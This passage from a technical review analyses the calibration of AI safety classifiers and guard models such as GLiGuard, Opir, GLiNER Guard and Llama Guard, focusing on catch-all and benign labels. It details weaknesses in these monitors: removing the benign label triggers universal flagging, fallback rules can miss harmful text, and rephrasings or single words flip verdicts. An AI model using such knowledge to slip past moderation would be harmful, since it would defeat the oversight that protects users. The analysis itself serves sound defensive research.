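Kev-4B's odds were almost perfectly stable, but it lost the most accuracy as the list grew, because each irrelevant option kept its own score and some outscored the correct option. Jev lost less accuracy, which suggests that reading the options together helps a model discount the irrelevant ones. The three models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of Jev's advantage comes from joint scoring.

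### Why a catch-all should not be independent

Rajput and colleagues added only ordinary labels as options, and they removed CLINC150's out-of-scope class before the test. Their study therefore doesn't directly show what happens when a user adds "none of the above". The results make it likely that the odds between the other options would change, but don't show by how much or in which direction. Munot's tests did include a catch-all, but they measured how often the models chose it, not how it affected the odds between the other options.

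Independence of irrelevant alternatives would also be the wrong standard for a catch-all, because what a catch-all covers depends on the other options listed. Suppose $A$ has a probability of 0.90, $B$ has 0.06 and "none of the above" has 0.04. If a user deletes $A$, keeping the odds between the remaining options fixed would give $B$ 0.60 and "none of the above" 0.40. But every input that belonged to $A$ now belongs to "none of the above", so the correct probabilities are 0.06 and 0.94. A model that scores each option without seeing the others can't make this correction, because "none of the above" has no definite meaning without the list. A model that reads the options together can, but Munot's legal cases suggest that it won't always do so.

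### Does Jev drop an "uncertain" share?

In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) argues that the catch-all problem remains even when the options are "True" and "False" and one of them must be right, because Jev's list answers still leave something out.

Porcedda wrote 365 questions about propositions whose probabilities follow from the text. For example, if a box holds 800 zors and 200 nifs, the probability of drawing a zor is 0.8. Jev answered each question as yes/no, as a choice between "True" and "False", and as a rating on ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". Porcedda converted the rating to a number between 0 and 1 by averaging the levels. The mean distance from the correct probability was 0.08 for yes/no, 0.11 for the rating and 0.24 for the true/false choice. The true/false choice gave "True" too high a probability, especially when the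 correct probability was above one half.

Porcedda explains this with three hidden shares that sum to 1: true ($T$), uncertain ($U$) and false ($F$). If Jev discards $U$ and divides the remainder by its total, the list answer is

$$P_{\text{list}}(\text{True})=\frac{T}{T+F}=\frac{T}{1-U}$$

This is the renormalisation that removed the benign label from the hand-worked monitor. To estimate the shares, Porcedda sets $T=\mu$ and assumes $U=\mu^{\alpha}(1-\mu)^{\beta}$. The best fit was $\alpha=0.530$ and $\beta=1.011$, and this curve explained 83% of the variance in Jev's list answers.

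For $\mu=0.4$, the formula gives $U=0.367$ and leaves $F=0.233$, so the list answer for "True" should be $0.4/0.633=0.632$. Porcedda shows how this could change a decision when a wrong action costs 100 and deferring costs 45. Acting as if the proposition is true looks best at 0.632, with an expected cost of 36.8, but at the corrected 0.4 acting as if it is false looks best, with an expected cost of 40. If the true probability could be anywhere from $T=0.4$ to $T+U=0.767$, the cautious choice is to defer.

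Correcting each list answer by converting it back through the curve halved the mean distance from the correct probability, from 0.24 to 0.12. Treating $U$ as a range reduced the distance to 0.07, but this score is more lenient because it counts any correct probability inside the range as a perfect answer, and the range was 0.29 wide on average.

The case for a hidden "uncertain" share is weaker. Because the model sets $T=\mu$, it takes the whole uncertain share out of "False", so removing $U$ can only raise "True". At $\mu=0.5$, the formula gives "True" 0.76, whereas an even-handed "don't know" would leave the two options equal. A bias toward "True", combined with overconfidence, would produce almost the same curve without any uncertain share. The last column below shows this by multiplying the logit of $\mu$ by 1.55 and adding 1.16, as Platt scaling might.

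| Rating $\mu$ | Uncertain share in Porcedda's model | List answer for "True" in Porcedda's model | Lean and overconfidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Porcedda also tested whether the uncertain share could be zero and decisively rejected this. But in this model, a share of zero means that the list answer equals the rating, so the test shows that the two forms of question disagree. Any explanation of the data would have to be consistent with that disagreement. Porcedda presents the model as an account of how Jev's answers are related, and says that it does not prove anything about how Jev works inside.

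The results of Li, He and Li count somewhat against the idea. Porcedda found that yes/no answers track $\mu$, and therefore $T$. If that is right, the answer to a yes/no question about the opposite statement should be $F$, and the two answers should sum to $1-U$, or about 0.7 at Porcedda's average. Li, He and Li found that the two answers summed to 1.05, and Jev answered "no" to both questions in only one of 480 pairs. This isn't conclusive, because their texts were very different from Porcedda's probability puzzles. A more direct test would add "uncertain" as a third option to Porcedda's own questions and check whether it receives the predicted share.

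## Safety encoders with a benign label: GLiGuard, Opir and GLiNER Guard

Hosted decision models such as Jev don't expose their logits, so outsiders can only infer how one option affects another. Three safety classifiers from 2026, GLiGuard, Opir and GLiNER Guard, have public weights and published designs. All can score a list of harms that includes a catch-all class. They are encoders, compact networks that process a whole text at once and return scores without generating text.

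### Labels and text in one sequence

GLiGuard, Opir and GLiNER Guard all descend from GLiNER, a 2023 model that finds names of people, places and other things in a text. The user describes in words the types of thing to find, and the network processes this list together with the text. GLiClass applied this design to classification. *GLiNER2* (Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) combined name-finding and classification in one model, with a softmax for single-label tasks and sigmoids for multi-label ones.

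Scoring all the labels in one pass is much faster than making a separate pass for each. On a CPU, GLiNER2 took 0.13 seconds to score a text against 5 labels and 0.21 seconds for 50. A model that made a separate pass for each label took 1.7 and 16.9 seconds. It was also slightly less accurate, averaging 69% over seven datasets against GLiNER2's 72%.

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, adapted GLiNER2 to check the prompts that users send to a chatbot and the chatbot's responses. Their model has 0.3 billion parameters and works as follows:

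1. Software writes the tasks and their labels in front of the text, with a special marker before each label. One task asks whether the text is safe or unsafe. A second lists 14 harm categories, such as "violence and weapons" and "privacy violation", plus BENIGN. A third lists 11 jailbreak strategies, which are ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules, plus another BENIGN. A fourth asks whether a response refuses the request.
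2. The encoder processes the whole sequence. Every position can draw on every other, so the vector at a label's marker ends up carrying information about the text and about the other labels.
3. A small two-layer network, the same one for every label, turns each marker's vector into a logit.
4. A softmax turns the "safe" and "unsafe" logits into probabilities. Each harm label and each jailbreak label gets its own sigmoid.

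For a harm label $i$, this gives

$$z_i=\psi\bigl(h_i(x,\mathcal{L})\bigr),\qquad p_i=\sigma(z_i)$$

where $x$ is the text, $\mathcal{L}$ is everything on the list, $h_i$ is the vector at the label's marker and $\psi$ is the shared network. Steps 3 and 4 treat each harm label separately. All the dependence on the list enters through $h_i$, which makes GLiGuard an example of joint scoring with sigmoids.

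The list $\mathcal{L}$ includes the labels of every task in the request. Adding the jailbreak task could therefore change the harm scores, and deleting BENIGN from the harm task could change even the safe/unsafe result. Jugaad's *GLiNER2.5 Multi*, a page about a later model in the same family, mentions that labels can interfere with each other when a request contains many, but gives no figure for the size of the effect. The company's software can split a long list into groups of related labels to avoid the interference.

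### Training with one true label per text

For the harm and jailbreak tasks, training minimises the usual yes/no loss, added up over the $M$ labels on the list:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if label $i$ is true of the text and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible network, the loss is lowest when each $p_i$ is the true probability of its label, whatever other labels are on the list. So a perfectly trained GLiGuard would give violence the same score with or without BENIGN on the list.

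Early versions were overconfident, and Zaratiana and colleagues added an entropy regulariser, a term that favours less extreme probabilities. *GLiNER multi-task* (2024) had used label smoothing for a similar purpose, replacing the targets 0 and 1 with slightly softer values. Such terms reduce overconfidence but don't aim at calibration. If the regulariser subtracts $\lambda$ times the entropy of each score, and $\eta$ is the label's true probability, the loss is lowest where

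$$\eta=p+\lambda\,z\,p(1-p)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a label that is true 92% of the time would get a score of 0.90. A label that is true half the time would still get 0.50, because its logit $z$ is zero.

The training labels have more effect on what the scores mean. The texts came from WildGuardTrain, a dataset that marks prompts and responses as safe or unsafe but has no labels for GLiGuard's harm categories. GPT-4.1 picked one of the 14 categories for each unsafe text, and safe texts automatically got BENIGN. So although the harm task was built as multi-label, each training text had exactly one true label.

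On average, scores calibrated on such data sum to 1 across the full list, even though the sigmoids don't constrain the sum. In that data, a scam that also exposes someone's private data counts as a positive example of one harm and a negative example of the other. A privacy score therefore estimates the chance that GPT-4.1 would choose privacy as the category, which is lower than the chance that the text violates someone's privacy.

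In the jailbreak task, BENIGN means "safe prompt" rather than "no jailbreak strategy". GPT-4.1 had to assign one of the 11 strategies to every unsafe prompt, even a blunt request that used none of them, and it labelled harmless prompts BENIGN even when they were full of jailbreak tricks.

During training, the software shuffled the labels at every step and dropped each one from the list with a probability of 0.15. If it dropped true labels as readily as false ones, as the description implies, the network saw two informative kinds of example:

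- **A safe text without BENIGN on the list.** Every remaining target is 0, so the network learns to keep all the harm scores low without a catch-all to take their place.
- **An unsafe text without its own harm on the list.** BENIGN's target is also 0, although none of the listed harms applies. This teaches the network the "ordinary content" meaning of BENIGN, not the "no listed harm" meaning.

GLiGuard's harm list also contains "other", for harms that fit none of the 13 named categories, so a text with such a harm doesn't have to be labelled benign.

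### The threshold, the fallback and the verdict

GLiGuard returns every harm label that scores at least 0.5. If none does, it returns the label with the highest score. The text counts as unsafe if the safe/unsafe task returns "unsafe" or the harm task returns any label other than BENIGN. The table applies these rules to invented scores for three of the labels, assuming that the safe/unsafe task returns "safe" and every other harm label scores close to zero.

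| Text | Violence | Fraud | BENIGN | Labels returned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | BENIGN, by fallback | Safe |
| A, BENIGN deleted | 0.30 | 0.20 | not listed | Violence, by fallback | Unsafe |
| B, BENIGN deleted | 0.002 | 0.001 | not listed | Violence, by fallback | Unsafe |
| C | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.49 | BENIGN, by fallback | Safe |
| D | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | Violence, by fallback | Unsafe |
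| E | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Violence and BENIGN | Unsafe |

Without BENIGN in the label list, the verdict on text A changes from safe to unsafe, although its violence score stays at 0.30. Text B shows that any text would be judged unsafe, because the fallback then always returns some harm, however low its score, and any harm makes the verdict unsafe. Training prepares the network for lists without BENIGN, but the decision rule can't return a safe verdict for them.

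Texts C and D show a subtler effect. Let $h$ be the highest harm score and $b$ the BENIGN score. Apart from exact ties, the harm task raises an alarm when

$$h>\min(0.5,\;b)$$

A harm triggers an alarm if its score reaches 0.5 or exceeds $b$. BENIGN therefore sets the alarm threshold for each text, and deleting it has the same effect as setting that threshold to zero. This is why a violence score of 0.12 triggers an alarm for text D but a score of 0.48 doesn't for text C.

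The fallback can also miss a text that is probably harmful. If BENIGN scores 0.40 and three harms score 0.20 each, the scores fit the one-label training data and imply a 60% chance of harm, but the harm task returns BENIGN because no single harm scores higher. The safe/unsafe task might catch such a text, since it doesn't require identifying the specific harm.

The official repository, Fastino's *GLiGuard*, recommends a threshold of 0.4 for the harm and jailbreak tasks, while its benchmark scripts use 0.5 by default. At 0.4, both violence and BENIGN pass for text C, and the verdict becomes unsafe. The training data may help explain the lower value. If the scores sum to 1, two labels can both exceed 0.4 but not 0.5.

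The rules for the verdict also differ in which outputs they use. Zaratiana and colleagues use the safe/unsafe answer and the harm labels. Fastino's repository also uses the jailbreak labels for prompts. The software described in Mozilla.ai's *GLiGuard* uses the safe/unsafe answer and the jailbreak labels but not the harm labels. In that software, deleting BENIGN from the jailbreak list would flag every text if the fallback applies, while deleting it from the harm list could change the verdict only by shifting other scores.

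### When BENIGN and a harm both pass

Text E scores 0.55 for violence and 0.80 for BENIGN. If BENIGN means "no listed harm", the two scores are inconsistent, as the sigmoid scores for the traffic message were. They are also inconsistent with GLiGuard's training data, where no text was labelled both BENIGN and violent.

The verdict is based on the harm score, regardless of the BENIGN score. This alarm has a 55% chance of being right if the violence score is accurate, but at most a 20% chance if the BENIGN score is. Preferring the harm label makes sense when a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm, but it gives no estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. Mozilla.ai's software leaves its overall score field empty and reports only the verdict and the labels.

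A developer could instead forbid contradictory answers. GLiNER2.5 offers a classifier that accepts rules such as "this label in one task excludes that label in another" and searches for the best permitted combination. Suppose the safe/unsafe task gives "safe" 0.80, the harm task gives violence 0.55, and a rule says that "safe" excludes violence. If the classifier picks the combination with the highest product of probabilities, the candidates are:

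| Combination | Product |
|---|---|
| Safe, no violence | 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36 |
| Unsafe, violence | 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11 |
| Unsafe, no violence | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 |

The answer is "safe", whereas GLiGuard's rule gives "unsafe". Forbidding the contradiction makes the output consistent, but whether it also makes it more accurate depends on which score was wrong.

### What the harm labels add to the verdict

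Zaratiana and colleagues measured how the extra tasks affect the verdict on five collections of prompts. The figures are macro F1 scores:

| Verdict based on | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe answer alone | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| With harm labels | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
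| With jailbreak labels | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| With both | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The harm labels raise the average by 0.7 points. The gains come from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where a high proportion of prompts are harmful. On the other three collections, the average falls from 82.0 to 80.6. This is expected, because the rule can only add flags, and extra flags cause few errors where few prompts are harmless. For responses, the harm labels gain 2.1 points on HarmBench and lose 0.4 to 0.9 on each of three other collections, leaving the average at 82.7.

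GLiGuard's false alarms include labelling "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. Some of the benchmark labels are also doubtful. One collection labels a request to find a hit man as safe, so measuring GLiGuard's calibration against that label would count a high violence score as an error.

These F1 scores don't show whether GLiGuard is calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5, multiplying all its logits by 3 would leave every verdict in the table unchanged but turn a score of 0.70 into 0.93.

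### Opir and its 24 benign labels

GLiGuard covers all harmless content with one label, while Opir, which Knowledgator and Wordcab built on GLiClass, divides it among several. Opir's taxonomy has 996 labels on three levels, and one of the 16 top-level branches, "safe and benign", contains 24 of the most specific labels. The branch covers subjects such as defensive cybersecurity, harm prevention and appropriate refusals. Dividing harmless content this way gives the network several coherent groups to learn instead of a single, very varied one, as splitting the background does in wildlife recognition.

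The training data also include benign contrast examples, much like HaloGuard's harmless counterparts, to reduce false alarms on sensitive but harmless texts.

In a second training stage, on a tenth of the data, the developers randomly removed some labels from the lists, as GLiGuard's developers did, and added unrelated ones from elsewhere in the taxonomy. The added labels train the network to give low scores to labels that don't apply. The developers also inserted misleading instructions into some texts, such as a fake label or the word "safe" repeated many times. A model that processes labels and text in one sequence may need this training, since a user could write something that looks like part of the label list.

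In multi-label mode, Opir returns the labels that score above a threshold, 0.5 by default. It has no fallback, so it returns nothing if no label scores that high. At that default, it doesn't flag a text that scores 0.30 for violence and 0.20 for fraud, whether or not the label list includes a benign label. The example label lists for toxicity and jailbreaks in Opir's repository don't include one. Mozilla.ai's *Bielik Guard* describes a Polish classifier that works the same way, with five harm sigmoids and no benign label. A text passes if none of its scores exceeds the threshold.

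Without a fallback, deleting the benign label can still affect the results by changing the other logits, but it doesn't automatically flag every text. Having no fallback also makes an empty answer ambiguous, because it could mean that the text is harmless or that the model is unsure which harm is present.

*Opir* compares how often the models assigned the right categories. XSTest and most of OR-Bench test whether a model wrongly treats harmless requests as harmful.

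| Test | GLiGuard | Opir, large version |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| OR-Bench, main set | 72.5% | 50.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 53.5% | 32.7% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | 59.8% | 40.6% |
| Average of all 17 tests | 39.9% | 54.3% |

Opir did better overall and on XSTest, but much worse on all three parts of OR-Bench. Its developers say it matches these prompts to broader benign categories and abstains more often. They call this a calibration problem and plan to add OR-Bench-style contrast examples.

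This may be a calibration problem, but accuracy alone can't show whether it is. If the correct benign label usually ranks first with a score of 0.4, the scores are too low and a lower threshold would fix most of the errors. If a wrong label ranks first, recalibrating every score with the same increasing function wouldn't help, because the wrong label would still rank first. The loss on the toxic prompts also suggests that the problem isn't limited to harmless texts that look harmful.

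The developers suspect that GLiGuard's training data included prompts like those in OR-Bench, but Zaratiana and colleagues name only WildGuardTrain as the source of its training texts. GLiGuard's fallback is another possible explanation. If the correct label is BENIGN and it scores 0.45, GLiGuard still returns it, while Opir returns nothing and gets the answer wrong. Running Opir with a fallback, or GLiGuard without one, would test this.

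In Mozilla.ai's tests, which counted jailbreak labels but not harm labels, GLiGuard wrongly flagged 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and 18% of those in XSTest. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because they measure verdicts rather than categories.

Opir's training settings give a more specific reason to check its calibration. They include focal loss with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.7. In the usual form of this loss, $\alpha$ multiplies the penalty for labels that are true and $1-\alpha$ the penalty for labels that are false. If that weighting acts alone, the best score for a label with true probability $\eta$ is

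$$p=\frac{0.7\,\eta}{0.7\,\eta+0.3\,(1-\eta)}$$

A label that is true 30% of the time then gets a score of exactly 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag anything with more than a 30% chance of belonging to a category. (The settings also give the loss's exponent as −1, which probably means the developers switched off the part of the loss that depends on the model's confidence.) That threshold may be sensible for a safety filter, but a user who takes the scores as probabilities would overestimate the risk. The repository advises users to calibrate thresholds on representative traffic, separately for prompts, responses and high-risk categories.

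### GLiNER Guard: labels processed jointly or separately

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) trains two small models that differ mainly in how they process labels. The paper also shortens the name to "GLiGuard", but its models share only an ancestor with Fastino's. The joint version processes the labels and the text in one sequence. The other version encodes the labels and the text separately with the same network and then compares the results, so a website with a fixed list of labels can compute the label vectors once and reuse them.

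| F1 on unsafe texts | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 75.7 | 74.4 |
| StrongReject | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| PolyGuard, prompts | 66.2 | 69.5 |
| PolyGuard, responses | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| Average | 73.8 | 74.3 |

Joint processing gave no overall advantage here. But these tests only covered classifying text as safe or unsafe, and when the only two labels are opposites, one can add little information about the other. A comparison on the harm categories would be more informative. The model card for the joint version, HiveTrace's *GLiNER Guard*, lists 30 labels for harmful content and 15 for attacks on AI systems, with "none" as the last label on each list. The card for the separate version has the same lists.

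Deleting "none" can change the other logits in the joint version but should leave them exactly the same in the separate version, if the network encodes each label on its own, as an earlier GLiNER model with separate encoding did. Separate encoding is a drawback for "none" itself, as it was in the decision models, because its score can't adapt to the harms listed. The joint version could adjust that score if it has learned to.

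But it may not adjust well to unfamiliar lists. According to HiveTrace's cards, the models can handle labels outside their training taxonomy, but Minko and colleagues found that both small versions did very poorly on other tasks. When sorting banking questions into 77 types, the joint version was right 8% of the time and the separate one 1%, which is about the same as guessing. A user who renamed "none" to "ordinary message" might therefore get unreliable scores. A larger version, which started from a trained GLiNER2 model, got 59% of the banking questions right.

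Minko and colleagues leave a fuller study of calibration to future work, but one of their experiments allows a rough check. They kept the joint version's answer when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the text to YuFeng-XGuard, a language model with 8 billion parameters. On the multilingual PolyGuard prompts, the results were:

| Confidence needed to keep the encoder's answer | Prompts passed on | F1 |
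|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 |
| 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 |
| 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 |
| XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 |

With a cut-off of 0.99, the encoder decided 38% of the prompts, and the combined F1 was 4.7 points below XGuard's own. The whole gap must come from those 38%, since XGuard decided the rest both alone and in the combined system. If half the test prompts are unsafe, this gap means the encoder got at least 9% of the prompts it decided wrong. A calibrated encoder would get at most 1% wrong at that confidence. The encoder therefore looks badly overconfident on this test, unless only about one prompt in twenty is unsafe. This calculation covers only the safe/unsafe scores, not "none" or the harm labels.

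### No published test removes the benign label

The papers, repositories and model cards for GLiGuard, Opir and GLiNER Guard report no experiment that removes the benign label and measures the effect. GLiGuard compares decision rules, but the comparison keeps BENIGN on the list and changes only which answers count towards the verdict. None of these sources gives an expected calibration error or a Brier score.

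If GLiGuard's software follows its published rule, deleting BENIGN makes the harm task flag every text. Opir's rule has no such effect. Deleting BENIGN could also change the other logits in any model that processes the labels together. The size and direction of those changes are unknown, as is their effect on calibration. The shifts measured in Jev are a poor guide, because Jev is a different kind of model and these encoders were not trained to divide a total probability of 1 among the harms.

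The experiment would be easy to run, since the weights are public and the models are fast. It would score the same few thousand texts with the full label list, with BENIGN deleted, and with BENIGN replaced by an irrelevant label such as "weather forecast". The third list keeps the number of labels the same, which would separate the effect of losing BENIGN from the effect of shortening the list. The fallback should be off, and the comparison should use the harm logits. With independent human labels for every harm, one could then check whether texts that score 0.30 for violence are labelled violent equally often under all three lists.

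## Guard language models that answer safe or unsafe

GLiGuard and similar models score a list of labels at once, but most guard models are language models trained to write a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, receives a policy and a conversation and writes either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a harm category. "Safe" is its benign class, and the single alternative, "unsafe", covers all the listed harms.

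### From verdict words to a probability

Before writing anything, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To score the verdict, software takes the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", $z_u$ and $z_s$, and applies a softmax to those two alone:

$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}$$

All other words drop out, as the benign label dropped out of the three-label monitor. Here are two texts with invented probabilities:

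| Text | "safe" | "unsafe" | All other words | "Unsafe" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2400 | 0.7500 | 0.0100 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.0024 | 0.0075 | 0.9901 | 0.76 |

For text B, the model was about to write something other than a verdict. Perhaps the text asks for a translation and the guard has started translating. The score of 0.76 is then based on less than 1% of the probability, but it looks exactly like the score for text A. Discarding the rest of the probability hides that the model isn't answering the question, unless an engineer records the discarded share next to the score. This loss is milder than losing a benign label, because under a fixed policy every text is either safe or unsafe, so the right answer is still on the list.

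Some of the discarded words may also be verdicts. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to "safe", 0.10 to "unsafe", 0.45 to "Unsafe" and 0.05 to "Safe". Using only the two lower-case words gives a 0.25 probability of "unsafe". Including the capitalized variants gives 0.55 out of 0.90, or 0.61, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

IBM's Granite Guardian adds up variants in this way. It answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text contains a defined risk. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, take the 20 most probable tokens, ignore capitals and surrounding spaces, and compute

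$$P(\text{risk})=\frac{\sum_{u\in U}p(u)}{\sum_{u\in U}p(u)+\sum_{s\in S}p(s)}$$

where $U$ contains the tokens that include "yes" and $S$ those that include "no". (Taken literally, this rule would also count "not" and "unknown" as "no".) The method still discards everything outside the two groups. However, when Padhi and colleagues looked for difficult examples to send to human annotators, they sorted texts by the larger of the two sums before rescaling. A text with 0.1 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" then comes before one with 0.5 for each, so the sorting also finds texts on which the model was about to write something else.

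### The first broad calibration study

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. All nine could judge chatbots' responses, and six could also judge users' prompts. The average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4 percentage points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the original Llama Guard. On responses it ranged from 11.4 for MD-Judge to 28.0 for a classifier from the HarmBench project. Most of the models were overconfident, and several gave more than half of their verdicts a probability above 90%.

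ECE varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, but 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most texts are harmless. When jailbreak techniques disguised the prompts, the six models' ECEs ranged from 34.9 to 69.3 points. WildGuard's ECE also varied with the chatbot that had written the response, from 9.2 points for Qwen to 37.3 for Koala. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so chance could explain part of that range.

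Liu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling. They fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and applied it to the other datasets. The average error on prompts barely changed, falling by 2.2 points at most. The average error on responses fell for eight of the nine models, by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

A temperature can improve calibration much more if the fitting data resemble the test data. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu mixed seven safety datasets, fitted a temperature on one half and tested it on the other. This reduced the ECE of six general-purpose language models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. Those models were more overconfident than most guards, so there was also more room for improvement.

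### Removing a preference for one verdict

A language model can favour one answer letter regardless of the text. Hu asked models to choose (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it alone. On a dataset of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. When Hu swapped the meanings of the letters, the model missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

Contextual calibration tries to measure this preference by giving the model an input with no content, such as a single space. If $p(x)$ is the probability of "safe" for a text and $p(\varnothing)$ is the probability for the blank input, the corrected probability $\hat p(x)$ satisfies

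$$\frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\Big/\frac{p(\varnothing)}{1-p(\varnothing)}$$

In logits, this subtracts the same constant from every text's score, like the correction to the monitor's benign logit. Unlike a temperature, it can therefore change verdicts. The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, or odds of about 3 to 1. With this adjustment, a prompt's "safe" score of 0.70 falls to 0.43, which changes the verdict to "unsafe".

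The method needs no labelled data, and Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six models. But two of their seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so any shift towards "unsafe" looks like an improvement on them. The last two columns below exclude these two datasets.

| Model | "Safe" for a blank prompt | ECE, all seven datasets: before | After | ECE, five mixed datasets: before | After |
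|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 22.7 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 22.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

On the mixed datasets, contextual calibration clearly helped only Aegis Defensive, which leaned towards "unsafe" even for a blank prompt, and the original Llama Guard, which leaned moderately towards "safe".

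Contextual calibration can go wrong with WildGuard because an empty message contains no harm and so belongs in the benign class. The model's 99.5% probability of "safe" for that message may therefore be correct, but contextual calibration treats all of it as bias and lowers another message's "safe" score from 0.99 to 0.33. A blank input is a fair reference when neither answer suits it, as when a model must call an empty film review positive or negative. If labelled messages are available, an engineer can fit the constant to them instead, as Platt scaling does.

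Contextual calibration with a blank reference works even worse for responses, raising the average error for seven of the nine models. Liu and colleagues used a space for both the prompt and the response, but a guard model's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" also depends on the prompt. When they paired real prompts with a blank response, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. A blank response is harmless after either kind of prompt, so the model was partly classifying the prompt, and no single constant can correct for that.

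Batch calibration replaces the blank input with a batch of real, unlabelled texts and divides each verdict's probability by the guard's average probability for that verdict over the batch. This works best when safe and unsafe texts are about equally common. If the guard's average for "safe" is 0.90 because 90% of the batch really is safe, a message that scores 0.90 drops to 0.50. Batch calibration reduced WildGuard's error from 5.0 to 3.8 points on the fairly balanced XSTest, but raised it from 6.3 to 30.6 on the all-harmful HarmBench prompts.

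### Sensitivity to wording

A single word can also change the verdict. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was blank and 18.2% when the prompt was just the word "unsafe". *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives a similar example with two polite refusals. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41.

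Researchers tested whether guards' judgments depend on wording by rephrasing responses without changing their meaning. Among responses that Llama Guard 3 had confidently judged unsafe, half had at least one rephrasing that it judged safe. The researchers then trained guards to give every version of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target pushed the guards towards "safe" and lowered their accuracy, so the researchers used a more cautious target when a few versions scored much safer than the rest. This training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%, although it was not designed to improve calibration.

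### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, presented LLaDA-Guard, which reverses the usual question. Instead of predicting a verdict from the text, it compares how well each verdict predicts the text. It works as follows:

1. Hide a random 15% of the tokens in the text.
2. Tell the model that the text is unsafe and record the log-probability it gives to the hidden tokens.
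3. Do the same with the label "safe".
4. Repeat with other random selections, three in all, and average.

The score $s$ is the scaled-up difference between the two log-probabilities, an estimate of

$$s=\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{safe})$$

By Bayes' rule, $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that the text is unsafe if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. For $s=2$, this probability is 0.88, but if only 1% of messages were unsafe, the same score would imply a probability of 0.07. Even a perfectly estimated score therefore needs correcting for prevalence.

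Lek and colleagues compared their model with 12 existing guards on seven datasets kept out of its training. The table shows five of the 13 models. The last two columns split the average ECE to show the influence of BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses.

| Model | Average ECE | Log-loss | ECE on BeaverTails | Average ECE on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 7.9 |
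| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51 | 0.47 | 26.6 | 6.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91 | 0.48 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.74 | 1.69 | 27.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84 | 0.48 | 12.0 | 14.2 |

LLaDA-Guard has a lower average ECE than Llama Guard 3 only because of BeaverTails. Its advantage in log-loss is more convincing because log-loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its log-loss, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some errors with extreme confidence.

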